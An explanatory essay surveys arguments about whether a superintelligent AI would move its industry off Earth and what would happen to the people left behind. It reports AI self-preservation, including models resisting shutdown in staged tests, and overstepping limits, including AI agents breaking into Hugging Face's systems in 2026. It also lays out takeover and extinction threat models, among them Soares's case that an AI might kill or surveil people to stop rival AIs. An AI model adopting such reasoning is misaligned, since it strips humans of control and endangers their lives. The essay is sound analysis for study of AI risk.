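# Would an AI move off Earth, and what would happen to the people left behind?

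## What it would mean for an AI to leave Earth

Today's AI systems run almost entirely in data centres on Earth, and they depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts. Since at least the 1970s, writers in robotics, philosophy and AI safety have asked whether a much more capable system would stay here. The discussion mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. If such a system directed its own industry, it might relocate, meaning that it would move the main base of its computing and factories to orbit, the Moon, Mars or the asteroids. Writers disagree about what would then happen to the people who stayed behind.

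Suppose an AI runs in thirty data centres on several continents, with one working copy in a small installation on the Moon. A war then brings down the power grids and, within weeks, all thirty data centres. The lunar copy keeps running, but whether it is still running ten years later depends on what is on the Moon besides the computer.

### A copy, an outpost and an industrial base

"The AI has a backup on the Moon" could describe three very different things.

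The least of them is a stored copy of the software, which is small and cheap but does nothing until someone loads it onto a powered computer. In the essay *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, the Stanford roboticist Moravec (1978) described such a copy of an uploaded human mind. If an accident destroyed the machine housing the mind, a tape could restore the mind to a blank computer, minus whatever had happened since the recording. If a disaster left no one to provide that computer, the tape could not restore the mind.

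A running outpost has chips, solar panels and perhaps some robots, so it can compute and act, but it cannot make replacements for them. If a tenth of its remaining machines fail each year and no more rockets come, half are gone in under seven years and about 4% are left after thirty. An orbital data centre (satellites that carry AI chips and run on their own solar power) is an outpost in this sense, however many satellites it has, as long as the chips and the rockets come from Earth. Moravec expected the first space industries to be dependent in this way, with people supervising the machines and buying raw materials from Earth or from human settlements in space.

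A self-sufficient industrial base is one whose machines can power, repair and replace themselves without people or supplies from Earth. Moravec imagined robot factories in the asteroids that mine, refine and build more robot factories. To succeed, he wrote, they must reproduce faster than they wear out. If the factories add 15% to their stock each year and lose 10%, the stock doubles about every fourteen years. But the base must also make every essential part faster than that part wears out. A base that can make its own girders, motors and panels but not its own chips is still an outpost. It could run longer without supplies from Earth than a base that makes no parts, but it would eventually fail.

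Only the self-sufficient base survives the loss of Earth long term. The stored copy may remain physically intact after the disaster, and the outpost may last for years, but neither can sustain itself without Earth.

Dispersal means keeping working copies at several sites, whether or not the AI abandons Earth. An AI could disperse for safety and still keep nearly all its industry here, and much of what people say about machines "leaving" describes only this kind of dispersal.

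### Why an AI might want to survive, and want more

Saying that an AI "wants" something can mean only that it picks actions according to how well they serve some goal, without implying that it has feelings. The classic argument that such a system would protect itself comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. The robot compares its options by their expected results, and because it can't win games while switched off, it avoids options that would lead to that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. Chin, in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), explains the self-preserving behaviour seen in tests of recent AI agents in the same way, as goal pursuit combined with tools and some awareness of the situation.

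Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a presentation of the paper, draws on economics to give a reason to expect an advanced AI to compare options this consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel and ending up no better off. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such faults, and the more it removes, the more it behaves like an agent maximising a single score.

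A later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), extends the argument to space and gives two reasons for an AI to expand there. The first is safety. Damage is usually local, so a system is safer if it spreads its data and copies across different places. The second is resources. More energy and matter help with most goals, most of both are in space, and whoever gets there first can keep others out. An AI that cares only about safety might stop after a few well-separated sites, while one that can always use more computing has no obvious point at which to stop.

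The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea as instrumental convergence, which holds that intermediate goals such as survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better technology and more resources are useful for a wide range of final goals. On this view, even a machine built to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to gather resources without limit and remove threats to itself.

The most careful test of this thesis on its own terms is *Instrumental Divergence*, by another philosopher, Gallow. Gallow supposes that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires, treats them as a random draw from all possible desires, and asks which choices they would favour. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. Gallow does find that the agent is somewhat more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve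 its present desires and keep more choices open later. But Gallow finds no better than even odds that it will act to promote its own survival or to acquire resources.

According to Gallow, part of the trouble is inferring that something would be rational to pursue because it would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but most people sensibly do not spend their lives chasing it. The same reasoning applies to a lunar base. Let *p* be the chance that a disaster destroys every site on Earth before the AI has finished its work, *s* the chance that the lunar base could then finish it, *V* the value the AI places on finishing, and *c* the cost of the base in the same units. Having the base is worth *p* × *s* × *V*, which is always positive, but building it makes sense only if that product exceeds *c*.

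That comparison depends mostly on the time horizon. Gallow's example of a modest goal is fetching a quart of milk as soon as possible, where *p* is practically zero and any preparation delays the milk. But suppose an AI has a goal that spans 10,000 years, and each year there is a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would end everything on Earth. Then *p* rises from about 0.1% over ten years to about 63% over the full period. The level of presence also matters, since a stored copy with no one to load it has an *s* close to zero.

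So the case for leaving depends on what the AI wants and for how long, which depends on how people build and train it. This is the main objection to treating the drives as universal. Omohundro allowed for it, calling the drives tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise concede in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that continued operation and extra resources could become useful to a system, depending on the system and its constraints, but that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power. Developers might train a system to finish bounded tasks and accept shutdown, and such a system might run a lunar base if asked and shut the base down when told.

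The objection also weakens Gallow's result, because developers do not draw goals at random. Gallow calls the influence of training a fair concern and sets it aside. Training could produce much tamer goals than a random draw would, or it could produce the persistent, far-reaching goals that a backup would serve, since those are useful in an agent that has to carry out long projects. Even on Gallow's assumptions, the agent may favour a backup when a disaster threatens every data centre at once, because surviving and keeping later choices open are then nearly the same thing.

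Experiments settle little about whether an AI would leave Earth. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. That rating rests on two studies. One put 16 models in staged crises where they faced shutdown, and models did resist. But the scenarios were set up so that a model could preserve its goal only through harmful action, and role-play could explain some of the behaviour. More importantly, neither study covered resource acquisition or precautions taken long in advance, such as building a base on the Moon. The two available studies of whether the systems could copy themselves and keep running unaided reached conflicting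 results.

### Two things people mean by a reserve

Some writers expect that an AI would leave Earth as a reserve once it had moved its industry to space. "Reserve" has two meanings, and Earth's future would be different under each.

In one sense, a reserve is a habitat, meaning all or part of Earth that an AI could have used but left fit for people. It needs breathable air, a tolerable climate, farmland and water. It can be any size and need not be self-governing, so the term covers both a single protected valley and a whole planet whose people govern themselves.

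In the other sense, Earth is a fallback, the place the AI would return to if its base on the Moon failed. An AI that wanted a fallback would have reason to protect chip plants, power stations, mines and launch sites. It might keep people alive for as long as it needed technicians to run them. Once robots could do that work, the need for a fallback would give it no reason to protect crops or cities, and it might prefer a cold, dry planet that is easier on machinery. An AI could therefore have every reason to preserve Earth as a fallback without having reason to preserve it as a habitat.

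### Loss of control, takeover, extinction and existential catastrophe

An AI's move off Earth could bring about one of these four outcomes without the others. This is a good reason to distinguish them, which discussions of AI risk often fail to do.

**Loss of control** is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Official definitions differ mainly on whether the state has to last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The January 2025 edition referred to having no clear path to regaining control, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI requires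 only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, in the brief announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

The panel was writing about an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition because people stopped it, but the panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it were all present in a real system. A lunar base that ignored commands would come closer to meeting the definition, because someone might have to fly there to switch it off.

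*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. For example, a company might still control its machines on the Moon when everyone else on Earth could not stop them. This would not meet the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which requires that nobody has control, but it might feel much the same to everyone outside the company.

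Humans could lose control of an AI without the AI taking over the world. For example, an AI might disobey its operators, fly to the asteroid belt and never contact Earth again. Nobody could correct it or shut it down, but governments would go on running the world as before.

**AI takeover** means that AI systems gain decisive power over the world against humanity's wishes, whether or not people survive. It would still be a takeover if AI systems controlled the armies, power grids and launch sites while billions of people lived on with no say in any of it.

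**Extinction** is the death of every human being. It could happen without a takeover or loss of control, for instance in a war between states whose AI weapons obeyed orders throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live in many places and circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain both why the disaster would be severe and why no group would survive and adapt.

**Existential catastrophe** covers extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A takeover need not be permanent. If people overthrew the machines after twenty years and rebuilt their institutions, the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe. If the machines' rule could never end, Sienicki and Sienicki would class it as permanent disempowerment, an existential outcome even for a population that is alive and prosperous. That leaves open whether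 a comfortable life in a reserve would count.

### Where the views divide

One view is that machines will leave because space suits them better, and people will keep Earth. Moravec pictured machines heading into the universe and leaving humanity behind. Another view is that an AI would use both Earth and space, because Earth's materials and factories are valuable and already at hand. A third is that an AI would deliberately keep all or part of Earth for people, because it cared about them at least a little or had some other reason to want them there.

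Five questions divide these views:

1. Which disasters would a move off Earth protect an AI from, given that some threats, such as a flaw in its own software, would travel with it?
2. Could machines sustain themselves away from Earth, down to making their own chips?
3. What would it cost an AI to leave Earth habitable, compared with what it could gain elsewhere?
4. Would distance make people safer, or would it mostly put the machines out of their reach?
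5. Does an AI that no longer needs Earth make human extinction less likely, or more?

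## The view that machines will leave and people will keep Earth

Several scientists have predicted that advanced AIs will move into space and people will keep Earth, because each group would then be in the environment that suits it. The prediction doesn't require the machines to be kind, because they would be going where most of the energy and raw materials are and would have little reason to fight over Earth.

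Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for this view for decades. In Tian Siqi's interview *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2024), he said he expected almost all AIs to be far from Earth soon, because most of the resources for building more of them are there. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler wrote in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that AIs will "leave the Earth, and never look back".

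### Why space might suit machines better

In *Falling Walls*, an essay for Scientific American (2017), Schmidhuber pointed out that the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Earth is a disc about 12,700 km across, 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts roughly one part in 2.2 billion of the light. No improvement in solar panels would let an AI on Earth's surface collect more than that. This is why Schmidhuber expects self-replicating machines to make the solar system's economy billions of times larger than today's.

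Most matter is beyond Earth too, but here the advantage of space is less clear. The Sun and the giant planets hold nearly all of it, mostly as hydrogen and helium. The asteroid belt, where Schmidhuber and Moravec put the first robot factories, has less than a thousandth of Earth's mass. Earth has about half of the rock and metal in the inner solar system. Asteroids are attractive mainly because their gravity is weak, so moving material off them takes little energy.

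Machines could also operate where people can't live. Tipler noted that no animal is adapted to life off Earth. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile of Moravec, Platt wrote that robots need no air, do not become disoriented in zero gravity, and can be shielded from radiation. It is harder to say whether they could also mine, refine and make chips there.

Much of what makes Earth pleasant for people hinders machines. According to *The Limits to AIs*, an essay by the chemist Ugo Bardi, a solar panel in orbit continuously receives 1,360 watts per square metre, while the best sites on the ground average about 200. The ratio is about seven, but Bardi puts the practical advantage at ten to fifteen. Clouds, damp and living growth make panels on the ground less productive, and gravity makes it expensive to lift anything off the planet. But air and water also carry heat away from computers, whereas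 in a vacuum heat can leave only as radiation. Bardi accepts that cooling would take careful engineering. A panel that yields ten times as much power in orbit is also worth putting there only if making and launching it costs less than ten times as much as a panel on the ground.

If all this is right, people and machines would want different places and would seldom compete. In The Hindu's interview *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), Schmidhuber said that you should fear people who share your goals, because you may have to fight them for the same thing. On this view, AIs would care mostly about other AIs, as frogs care mostly about other frogs. Schmidhuber added that people are smarter than frogs, yet there are still plenty of frogs, and made the same point about ants in an interview with BCG, a consultancy.

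The comparison with frogs is not very reassuring, because about two in five amphibian species are threatened with extinction even though people do not compete with frogs for food. People drain ponds, clear forests and spread disease, usually without thinking about frogs. Schmidhuber conceded in the same interview that humans have wiped out many species by accident. His argument is therefore a reason to think a deliberate war on humanity is less likely, but it does little to rule out careless destruction.

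Tipler's comparison has a similar problem. He wrote that humans came from East Africa's Rift Valley and almost all of them left, and he asked who would want to go back. But people kept using the valley even as humanity spread across the world. Millions live there today, and its flower farms supply shops in Europe.

Besides air and farmland, people also need copper, electricity and rare metals, as machines do. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) warns in passing that a superintelligence acting in the physical world could become a competitor for resources. Some people also want to live in space, where they and AIs would want the same asteroids. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025) quotes a writer named Wordsworth, who hopes that the whole biosphere will eventually extend beyond Earth.

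### A treeline between people and AIs

Bardi's essay, credited to Bardi "with Claude", Anthropic's AI model, gives more weight to competition. It starts from the competitive exclusion principle in ecology, under which two species that depend on the same limiting resource cannot coexist indefinitely. In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. A species can win such a contest without attacking the other if it can keep multiplying when food is too scarce for the other to do so.

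Bardi thinks the principle applies to AIs whether or not they want anything. Developers copy the models that perform well and discard the rest, so some kinds of AI spread at the expense of others. If AIs came to run their own industry, they and humans would compete for land, since solar panels and crops both need sunlit ground. In the extreme case, panels would cover the whole planet and nothing living would survive.

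Bardi thinks AIs might not crowd people off Earth, and uses the treeline to explain why. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above a certain altitude it is too cold for trees, and grass can grow without competition from them. Similarly, solar panels do badly in rainforests, in monsoon regions, on cloudy coasts and beyond about 60 degrees of latitude. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40% of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Because the minerals needed for panels and chips are limited, AIs would put their panels where each one yields most, in deserts and, above all, in orbit.

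People would keep only part of Earth under this arrangement. Bardi expects AIs to mine the remaining ores and perhaps keep some land near the equator. People would have the temperate and polar regions, where they would recycle metal from the ruins of the old civilisation and get power from wind and geothermal heat. Their numbers would fall, though Bardi thinks this could happen without extermination. But roughly 40% of people now live in the tropics, and those nearest the equator would have to move. Even if everyone found a home, humanity might never again have the minerals for an advanced industrial society, and a permanent loss like that could be an existential catastrophe.

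The boundary is also less strict than a real treeline, because solar panels still work in Scotland, just less well than in the Sahara. Bardi admits that AIs could cover the cloudier regions too. The shortage of minerals stops them, but that shortage would ease if they learned to mine the Moon and the asteroids.

A standard model of competition gives a more exact condition for human survival. Let *K* be the number of people Earth could support without machines, *M* the number of machines, and *a* the average number of people Earth can no longer support because of each machine. The human population then settles at *K* − *a* × *M*, so people survive only if *a* × *M* is less than *K*.

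Moving to space makes *a* smaller, because a satellite takes up no farmland, but it also lets *M* grow enormously. If Earth could support 10 billion people and there were 10<sup>15</sup> machines, people would survive only if the average machine displaced less than one hundred-thousandth of what one person needs to live, counting every mine, launch site and power station that the machines kept on Earth. Even if nearly all the machines were in space, the rest could still crowd people out.

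### Moravec's machines leave, then come back

In 1978 Moravec pictured machines heading into the universe and leaving humanity behind. By the 1990s he was telling a longer story with a different ending. Platt's profile contains most of it, often in paraphrase, and Moravec's own essays fill in several steps.

In this scenario, robots do every job better than people by about 2040. Companies run without human workers, and governments tax them and pay the money out as pensions. The retirement age gradually falls to birth, until everyone is retired. *The Age of Robots*, Moravec's 1993 essay, explains how retired people are supposed to stay in charge. Only humans can vote. Lawmakers write corporate law into the robot companies' basic motives, so that they have no desire to cheat, and "police" clauses require law-abiding companies to suppress any that break the law, by force if necessary. When Platt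 objected that the arrangement looked unstable, Moravec agreed and said that everything would depend on how people set it up.

The companies still compete, so they look for cheap energy, cheap materials and as little regulation as possible. The asteroid belt offers all three. A company needs to send only a small "seed colony" of robots, which use local ore and sunlight to build whatever they need, including more robots. At this stage people still control the parent company, which controls the colony.

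Then a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division in space unsupervised. The result, Moravec told Platt, is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". People lose control because the company no longer exists and the division can manage without it, not because any machine has rebelled or escaped.

These wild machines evolve quickly, turning the material around them into more machines and using all the sunlight they can reach. Moravec expected little open war, since fighting wastes energy and leaves both sides exposed to a third. They compete mainly by being clever, so they turn more and more of their matter into computers. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec said that robots at the outer frontier can always expand into empty space, while those nearer Earth have neighbours on every side and can grow only by making better use of the matter they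 already hold, including any rock that isn't yet computing.

In Moravec's scenario, the wild machines around Earth soon outstrip the tame ones that serve humanity, and are eventually tempted to use the planet. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec told Platt, though he said the takeover would be "swift and painless". The 1993 essay had suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence. But in *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec (1997) judged that the robots defending Earth would be helpless, and that they and the people they guarded might continue as simulations.

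So one of the earliest detailed accounts of machines leaving Earth ends with people losing the planet. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) summarises a gentler image from Moravec's book *Robot*, in which robots may surpass people so completely that people live like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. The reserve here would be a habitat. This resembles the long retirement in the earlier versions, which lasts only as long as the tame robots can keep the wild ones away.

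Moravec welcomed this sequence, mainly because he regarded the robots as humanity's children. He told Platt that they would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation means the extinction of its parents. He also thought that if people remained biological, a comet, a disease or a change in the Sun would sooner or later bring a disaster they could not survive. Tipler reasons similarly, and expects the last people on Earth to copy their minds into computers before the Sun engulfs the planet. More recently, *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that Musk has suggested humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still has concerns about AI safety.

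Moravec's other consolation was that the machines would remember us in detail. By his estimate, 10<sup>28</sup> bits could store every living person and their surroundings, while the matter in a single human body could in theory hold about 10<sup>45</sup> bits. Machines anywhere near that limit could simulate all of humanity with a tiny fraction of their capacity, and Moravec expected them to do so many times, out of interest in their own origins.

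Many people would not share Moravec's enthusiasm. The mathematician Roger Penrose called some of these ideas "horrific". Even a perfect simulation would not prevent extinction unless a simulated person is a continuation of the original. Philosophers disagree about that, and much of Moravec's optimism depends on it.

Simulation takes few resources, which also weakens the hope, shared by Schmidhuber, that AIs will protect us because they find us interesting. A machine that valued people only as part of its history could record Earth in fine detail and then take the planet apart. Schmidhuber expects AIs' fascination with life to be secure only until they fully understand it.

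### Do better resources elsewhere leave Earth unused?

An oil company that discovers a cheaper field usually keeps pumping from its old wells as long as the oil sells for more than it costs to extract. Similarly, an AI that found better resources in space could use both those and Earth's. It would leave Earth alone only if it expanded into space instead of using Earth, or if it soon had enough resources.

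An AI could plausibly build in space instead of on Earth while something it needs in both places is scarce. If it has a limited number of solar panels and each yields ten times as much energy in orbit, it will send them to orbit. Bardi makes this point about minerals. Such scarcity could protect much of Earth for as long as good sites in space remain empty.

How long that would be depends on how fast the machines multiply. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off roughly 19 trillion times as much. An industry that began at humanity's present scale would have to double about 44 times to use all of the Sun's output. That would take about 44 years at one doubling a year, or about 600 years at one doubling every fourteen years. These figures are generous, because the machines might run short of convenient matter much sooner. They might also form a Dyson swarm, a very large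 number of solar collectors around the Sun that together capture much of its light. This could darken Earth even if no machines landed here.

It would also not be enough for people to keep Earth if only most AIs left. Schmidhuber forecasts an economy billions of times larger than today's. If the AIs behind just a millionth of that economy stayed interested in Earth, their share would still be thousands of times larger than today's entire economy.

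The other possibility is that the AI stops expanding because it has enough. The economist Sergey Ivliev argues for this in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), which tries to explain why astronomers see no sign of vast alien engineering projects. As Tomaswick (2026) reports in *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Ivliev expects a rational AI to expand to guard against disaster, preserve knowledge and make scientific observations, not for conquest or prestige. It would also limit how far its probes could copy themselves. Sending backups to other stars would take little energy. A 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light needs about 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, which a large power station produces in about half a day.

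An empty-looking sky is weak evidence for this, since we would also see one if no one else had ever reached that stage, a possibility Tomaswick mentions. More importantly, by Omohundro's reasoning, a rational AI could want more resources without caring about prestige. An AI trying to prove as many theorems as possible, for example, would never have enough resources.

An AI that was easily satisfied would also have less reason to leave. For people to keep Earth as Tipler describes, an AI would have to be ambitious enough to move its industry off the planet but content to stop before it found a use for Earth, unless it had some separate reason to spare us.

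If there are many AIs, people would keep Earth only if every AI able to reach it left it alone, or if the others restrained those that didn't. Schmidhuber's own account of competition makes this hard to count on. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicted that users would give AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human goals, and that the availability of physical resources would help decide which AIs multiplied and became dominant. An AI that left Earth alone would give up resources that a less restrained rival could take.

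## The view that an AI would use Earth as well as space

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence would expand into space and also use Earth, killing everyone here. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They made their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. They answer "Probably not" on the supplement page titled *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*

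People who hold this view expect the AI to have uses for the planet and no reason to leave it alone, but they don't expect it to hate people. They rely on several separate arguments, some much stronger than others.

### Going to space doesn't mean giving up Earth

Tipler and Schmidhuber stress that space has far more energy than Earth. In the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares replied that an AI can harvest energy from both the Sun and Earth's biosphere. He argued that burning plants and animals for fuel is worthwhile if it yields more energy than it takes to collect them, however much more the Sun provides.

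Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions. At each step an agent acts in every region, drawing on a shared pool of resources, and it tries to maximise the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. Suppose it is indifferent to Earth, meaning that it places the same value on Earth whatever happens there. Let *u* be the best total it could reach without taking anything from Earth. They prove that every optimal plan takes something from Earth if two conditions hold:

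1. The agent can collect Earth's resources without diverting any that its plans elsewhere need.
2. With those resources, it can reach a total higher than *u*.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this argument against Tipler. Finding more energy elsewhere raises *u*, but it doesn't make Earth's energy useless. They note that each square metre of land receives roughly 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times that much energy in living matter. To establish that an indifferent AI would leave this energy alone, Tipler would have to show that collecting it would take more resources than it would provide.

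The theorem shows only that the AI would use something on Earth, which could be a single mine. To show that it would strip the whole planet, the theorem has to be applied again to each remaining piece of land, and it holds only while that piece would still raise the total. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy universe, extra resources are almost always useful. Each region is a string of bits, and the agent can burn bits in one region to improve another. It burns all the bits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. A real AI would be this thorough only if it always had a use for more resources.

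The first condition also allows for a delay before the AI uses Earth, while solar panels are scarce and work better in orbit. This delay protects people only until the AI can make enough panels for both places. The argument is therefore a strong reply to the view that distance and abundance alone would protect people.

### Arnault's $77 and the chimpanzees' forest

Some people doubt that an AI with a whole solar system would take Earth too. Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that an AI's ability to spare Earth is no assurance that it would. He compared the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who then had about $170 billion. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune was about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give that much to any one person, but nobody could safely rely on him to do it.

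Yudkowsky argues only that being able to afford something isn't a reason to pay for it, so Arnault's donations don't contradict him. Arnault's family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire, but he chose that cause because it mattered to him.

Arnault has to refuse most requests, since giving $77 to everyone alive would cost several times his fortune, whereas humanity would be asking an AI for just one planet. The comparison therefore makes refusal look more inevitable than it would be for an AI. But this difference doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to spare Earth's sunlight, because the AI would have its own uses for that light.

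Yudkowsky compares trying to buy the sunlight from an AI to trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if Arnault wanted a biscuit, he could get one more cheaply elsewhere. The principle of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but it does not show that the stronger country gains more by trading than by taking the weaker one's land. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades with people only while trade brings in more than force would.

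The supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies adds a comparison with chimpanzees. Both species, the common chimpanzee and the bonobo, are endangered, although many people care about them and almost nobody wants them dead. But people want timber and farmland, and they can take the chimpanzees' forest without giving up any land they already have.

This comparison is better than Schmidhuber's frogs at showing that some goodwill may not be enough. But the people who clear the forest are mostly not the people who donate to save it. A single AI that cared slightly about humans would weigh that concern in every decision, whereas many AIs might behave much more like humanity. A forest can also be a large part of a poor district's wealth, while Earth would be a tiny part of what a spacefaring AI owned. The comparison therefore fits best at the start of the expansion, when Earth is nearly all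 the AI has.

### The expansion starts here

Even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would have to start from Earth, where its first factories would be. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the simplest way to reach other solar systems would be to extract Earth's resources, leaving the planet uninhabitable. The AI wouldn't need to kill anyone to achieve its goals, but if it didn't care about people, it might not keep them alive.

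An AI might use Earth as well as space because rockets may be scarcer than solar panels, which weakens the hope that scarcity will send machines to orbit. Suppose its factories can make 100 gigawatts of panels a year but its rockets can lift only one gigawatt of them. The other 99 would be installed on the ground, even if every panel would do ten times better in orbit, because they would otherwise sit in a warehouse. The mines, power stations and chip plants that the AI needs first are also the ones people depend on.

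On the other hand, an AI could send a small colony to the asteroids, as Moravec imagined, and let it grow there. If 100 tonnes of machinery doubled in mass every year, it would exceed a million tonnes in under fourteen years. An AI that could build such a colony and could wait for it to grow would need little from Earth.

A lot depends on whether the AI is in a hurry. In a reply to Soares's essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that speeding up by a few days gains little for AIs as a group, but could let one AI take a much larger share of resources from its rivals. He thought conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner would have less need to rush, and the starting-point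 argument would depend more on the AI's indifference to people.

### One goal that can never be fully met

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI is unlikely to decide it has enough resources before it uses up Earth, because having even one goal that can never be fully satisfied would make it always want more. For example, a person who can breathe doesn't stockpile oxygen, but if they also want to make the world better, they will always have a use for more resources.

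The AI's total satisfaction can be written as *B* + *w* × *G*, where *B* comes from all the goals it can fully meet, *G* comes from one goal that more resources always advance, and *w* is the weight on that goal. Suppose the output of one nuclear power station is enough to bring *B* to its maximum. After that, the AI can do better only by increasing *G*, so it puts all its spare resources into that goal, even if *w* is tiny.

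Even a modest-sounding goal could lead an AI to use Earth as well as space. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red might spend more and more energy checking that the car was red, then build defences in case anyone tried to paint it blue. A satiable goal may also take a lot to satisfy, since an AI that would be content with one solar system might want all of ours.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that scenarios in which an AI uses Earth as well as space usually treat the AI as a single optimiser with one overriding goal, while living minds have many values that are often inconsistent. It adds that the texts used to train AIs contain many different human goals. But Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't depend on the AI having only one goal. They argue that the more complicated its goals are, the more likely it is that at least one is insatiable.

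A better objection is that an AI's goals may not simply add together. If they did, the insatiable goal would get whatever the others left over. But people's values often limit what they will do for their other goals, a point the philosopher David Thorstad makes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

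Like Gallow, Thorstad separates the claim that power would be useful from the claim that an agent would pursue it. Thorstad adds that even the second claim is too weak to show that AIs would cause an existential catastrophe. Many AIs would have to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, and Thorstad argues that the leading arguments don't establish that they would.

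Suppose an AI wants to be certain that a car is red and is already 99.9999% sure. Using the whole of Earth could then increase its confidence by at most one part in a million, and probably by much less if it had already used the rest of the solar system. The AI could never be fully certain, so it would still have a use for Earth, but even a slight aversion to killing people could outweigh that small gain.

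Thorstad also argues that AIs may well have fairly conventional values. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because an AI can condemn an obviously terrible plan in conversation and still behave badly when it has a task to finish, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Thorstad's stronger point is that the standard examples of misdirected goals are far from world conquest. In one, an AI trained to open chests in a simple game learned to collect keys instead.

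### Could developers build an AI that stops?

Developers might also limit an AI's goals. The SatisfIA project, introduced in *Aspiration-based designs*, is working on agents that try to meet a set of constraints instead of maximising a score. For example, an agent might have to keep a greenhouse between 20 and 25°C while using less than a kilowatt. An agent that met those constraints would have no reason to cover a desert with solar panels.

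Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page of the supplement. They say that a very lazy person's easiest option might be to create a hard-working servant, if that were possible. Similarly, an AI that settles for "good enough" could build a more ambitious AI to do its work, or remove its own limits. In a shorter version, *Can we just make it lazy?*, they say that such AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium".

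They expect training to produce only a surface habit of restraint, which would not last as the AI became smarter and changed itself. Their underlying reason is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler plan than pushing it a little, stopping, and making sure that nothing you build pushes harder. They call their arguments about lazy people and insatiable sums simplifications of this claim.

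The servant example shows that a lazy AI could build an ambitious one, but it doesn't show that it would. Many other plans would also be good enough for the lazy AI, and a designer could try to make its limits cover anything it builds. Whether those limits would survive in a superintelligence depends partly on how training works, and on that point Yudkowsky and Soares offer a prediction without experimental evidence.

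Their commercial argument doesn't depend on that prediction. Companies want AIs that keep working on hard problems, so a company whose AI stopped early would have a reason to build one that kept going. Even advocates of modest goals see limits to what such goals can do. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AIs the inexpensive things they want, but warns that AIs vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control.

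### People could build a rival

If people built one superintelligence, they might build another, which could compete with the first for the solar system or the galaxy. This gives even a contented AI a reason to act against people. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than alternatives such as making all the AI's infrastructure robust against any future rival, or monitoring people so closely that they could never build a rival, even if they tried to evade the monitoring.

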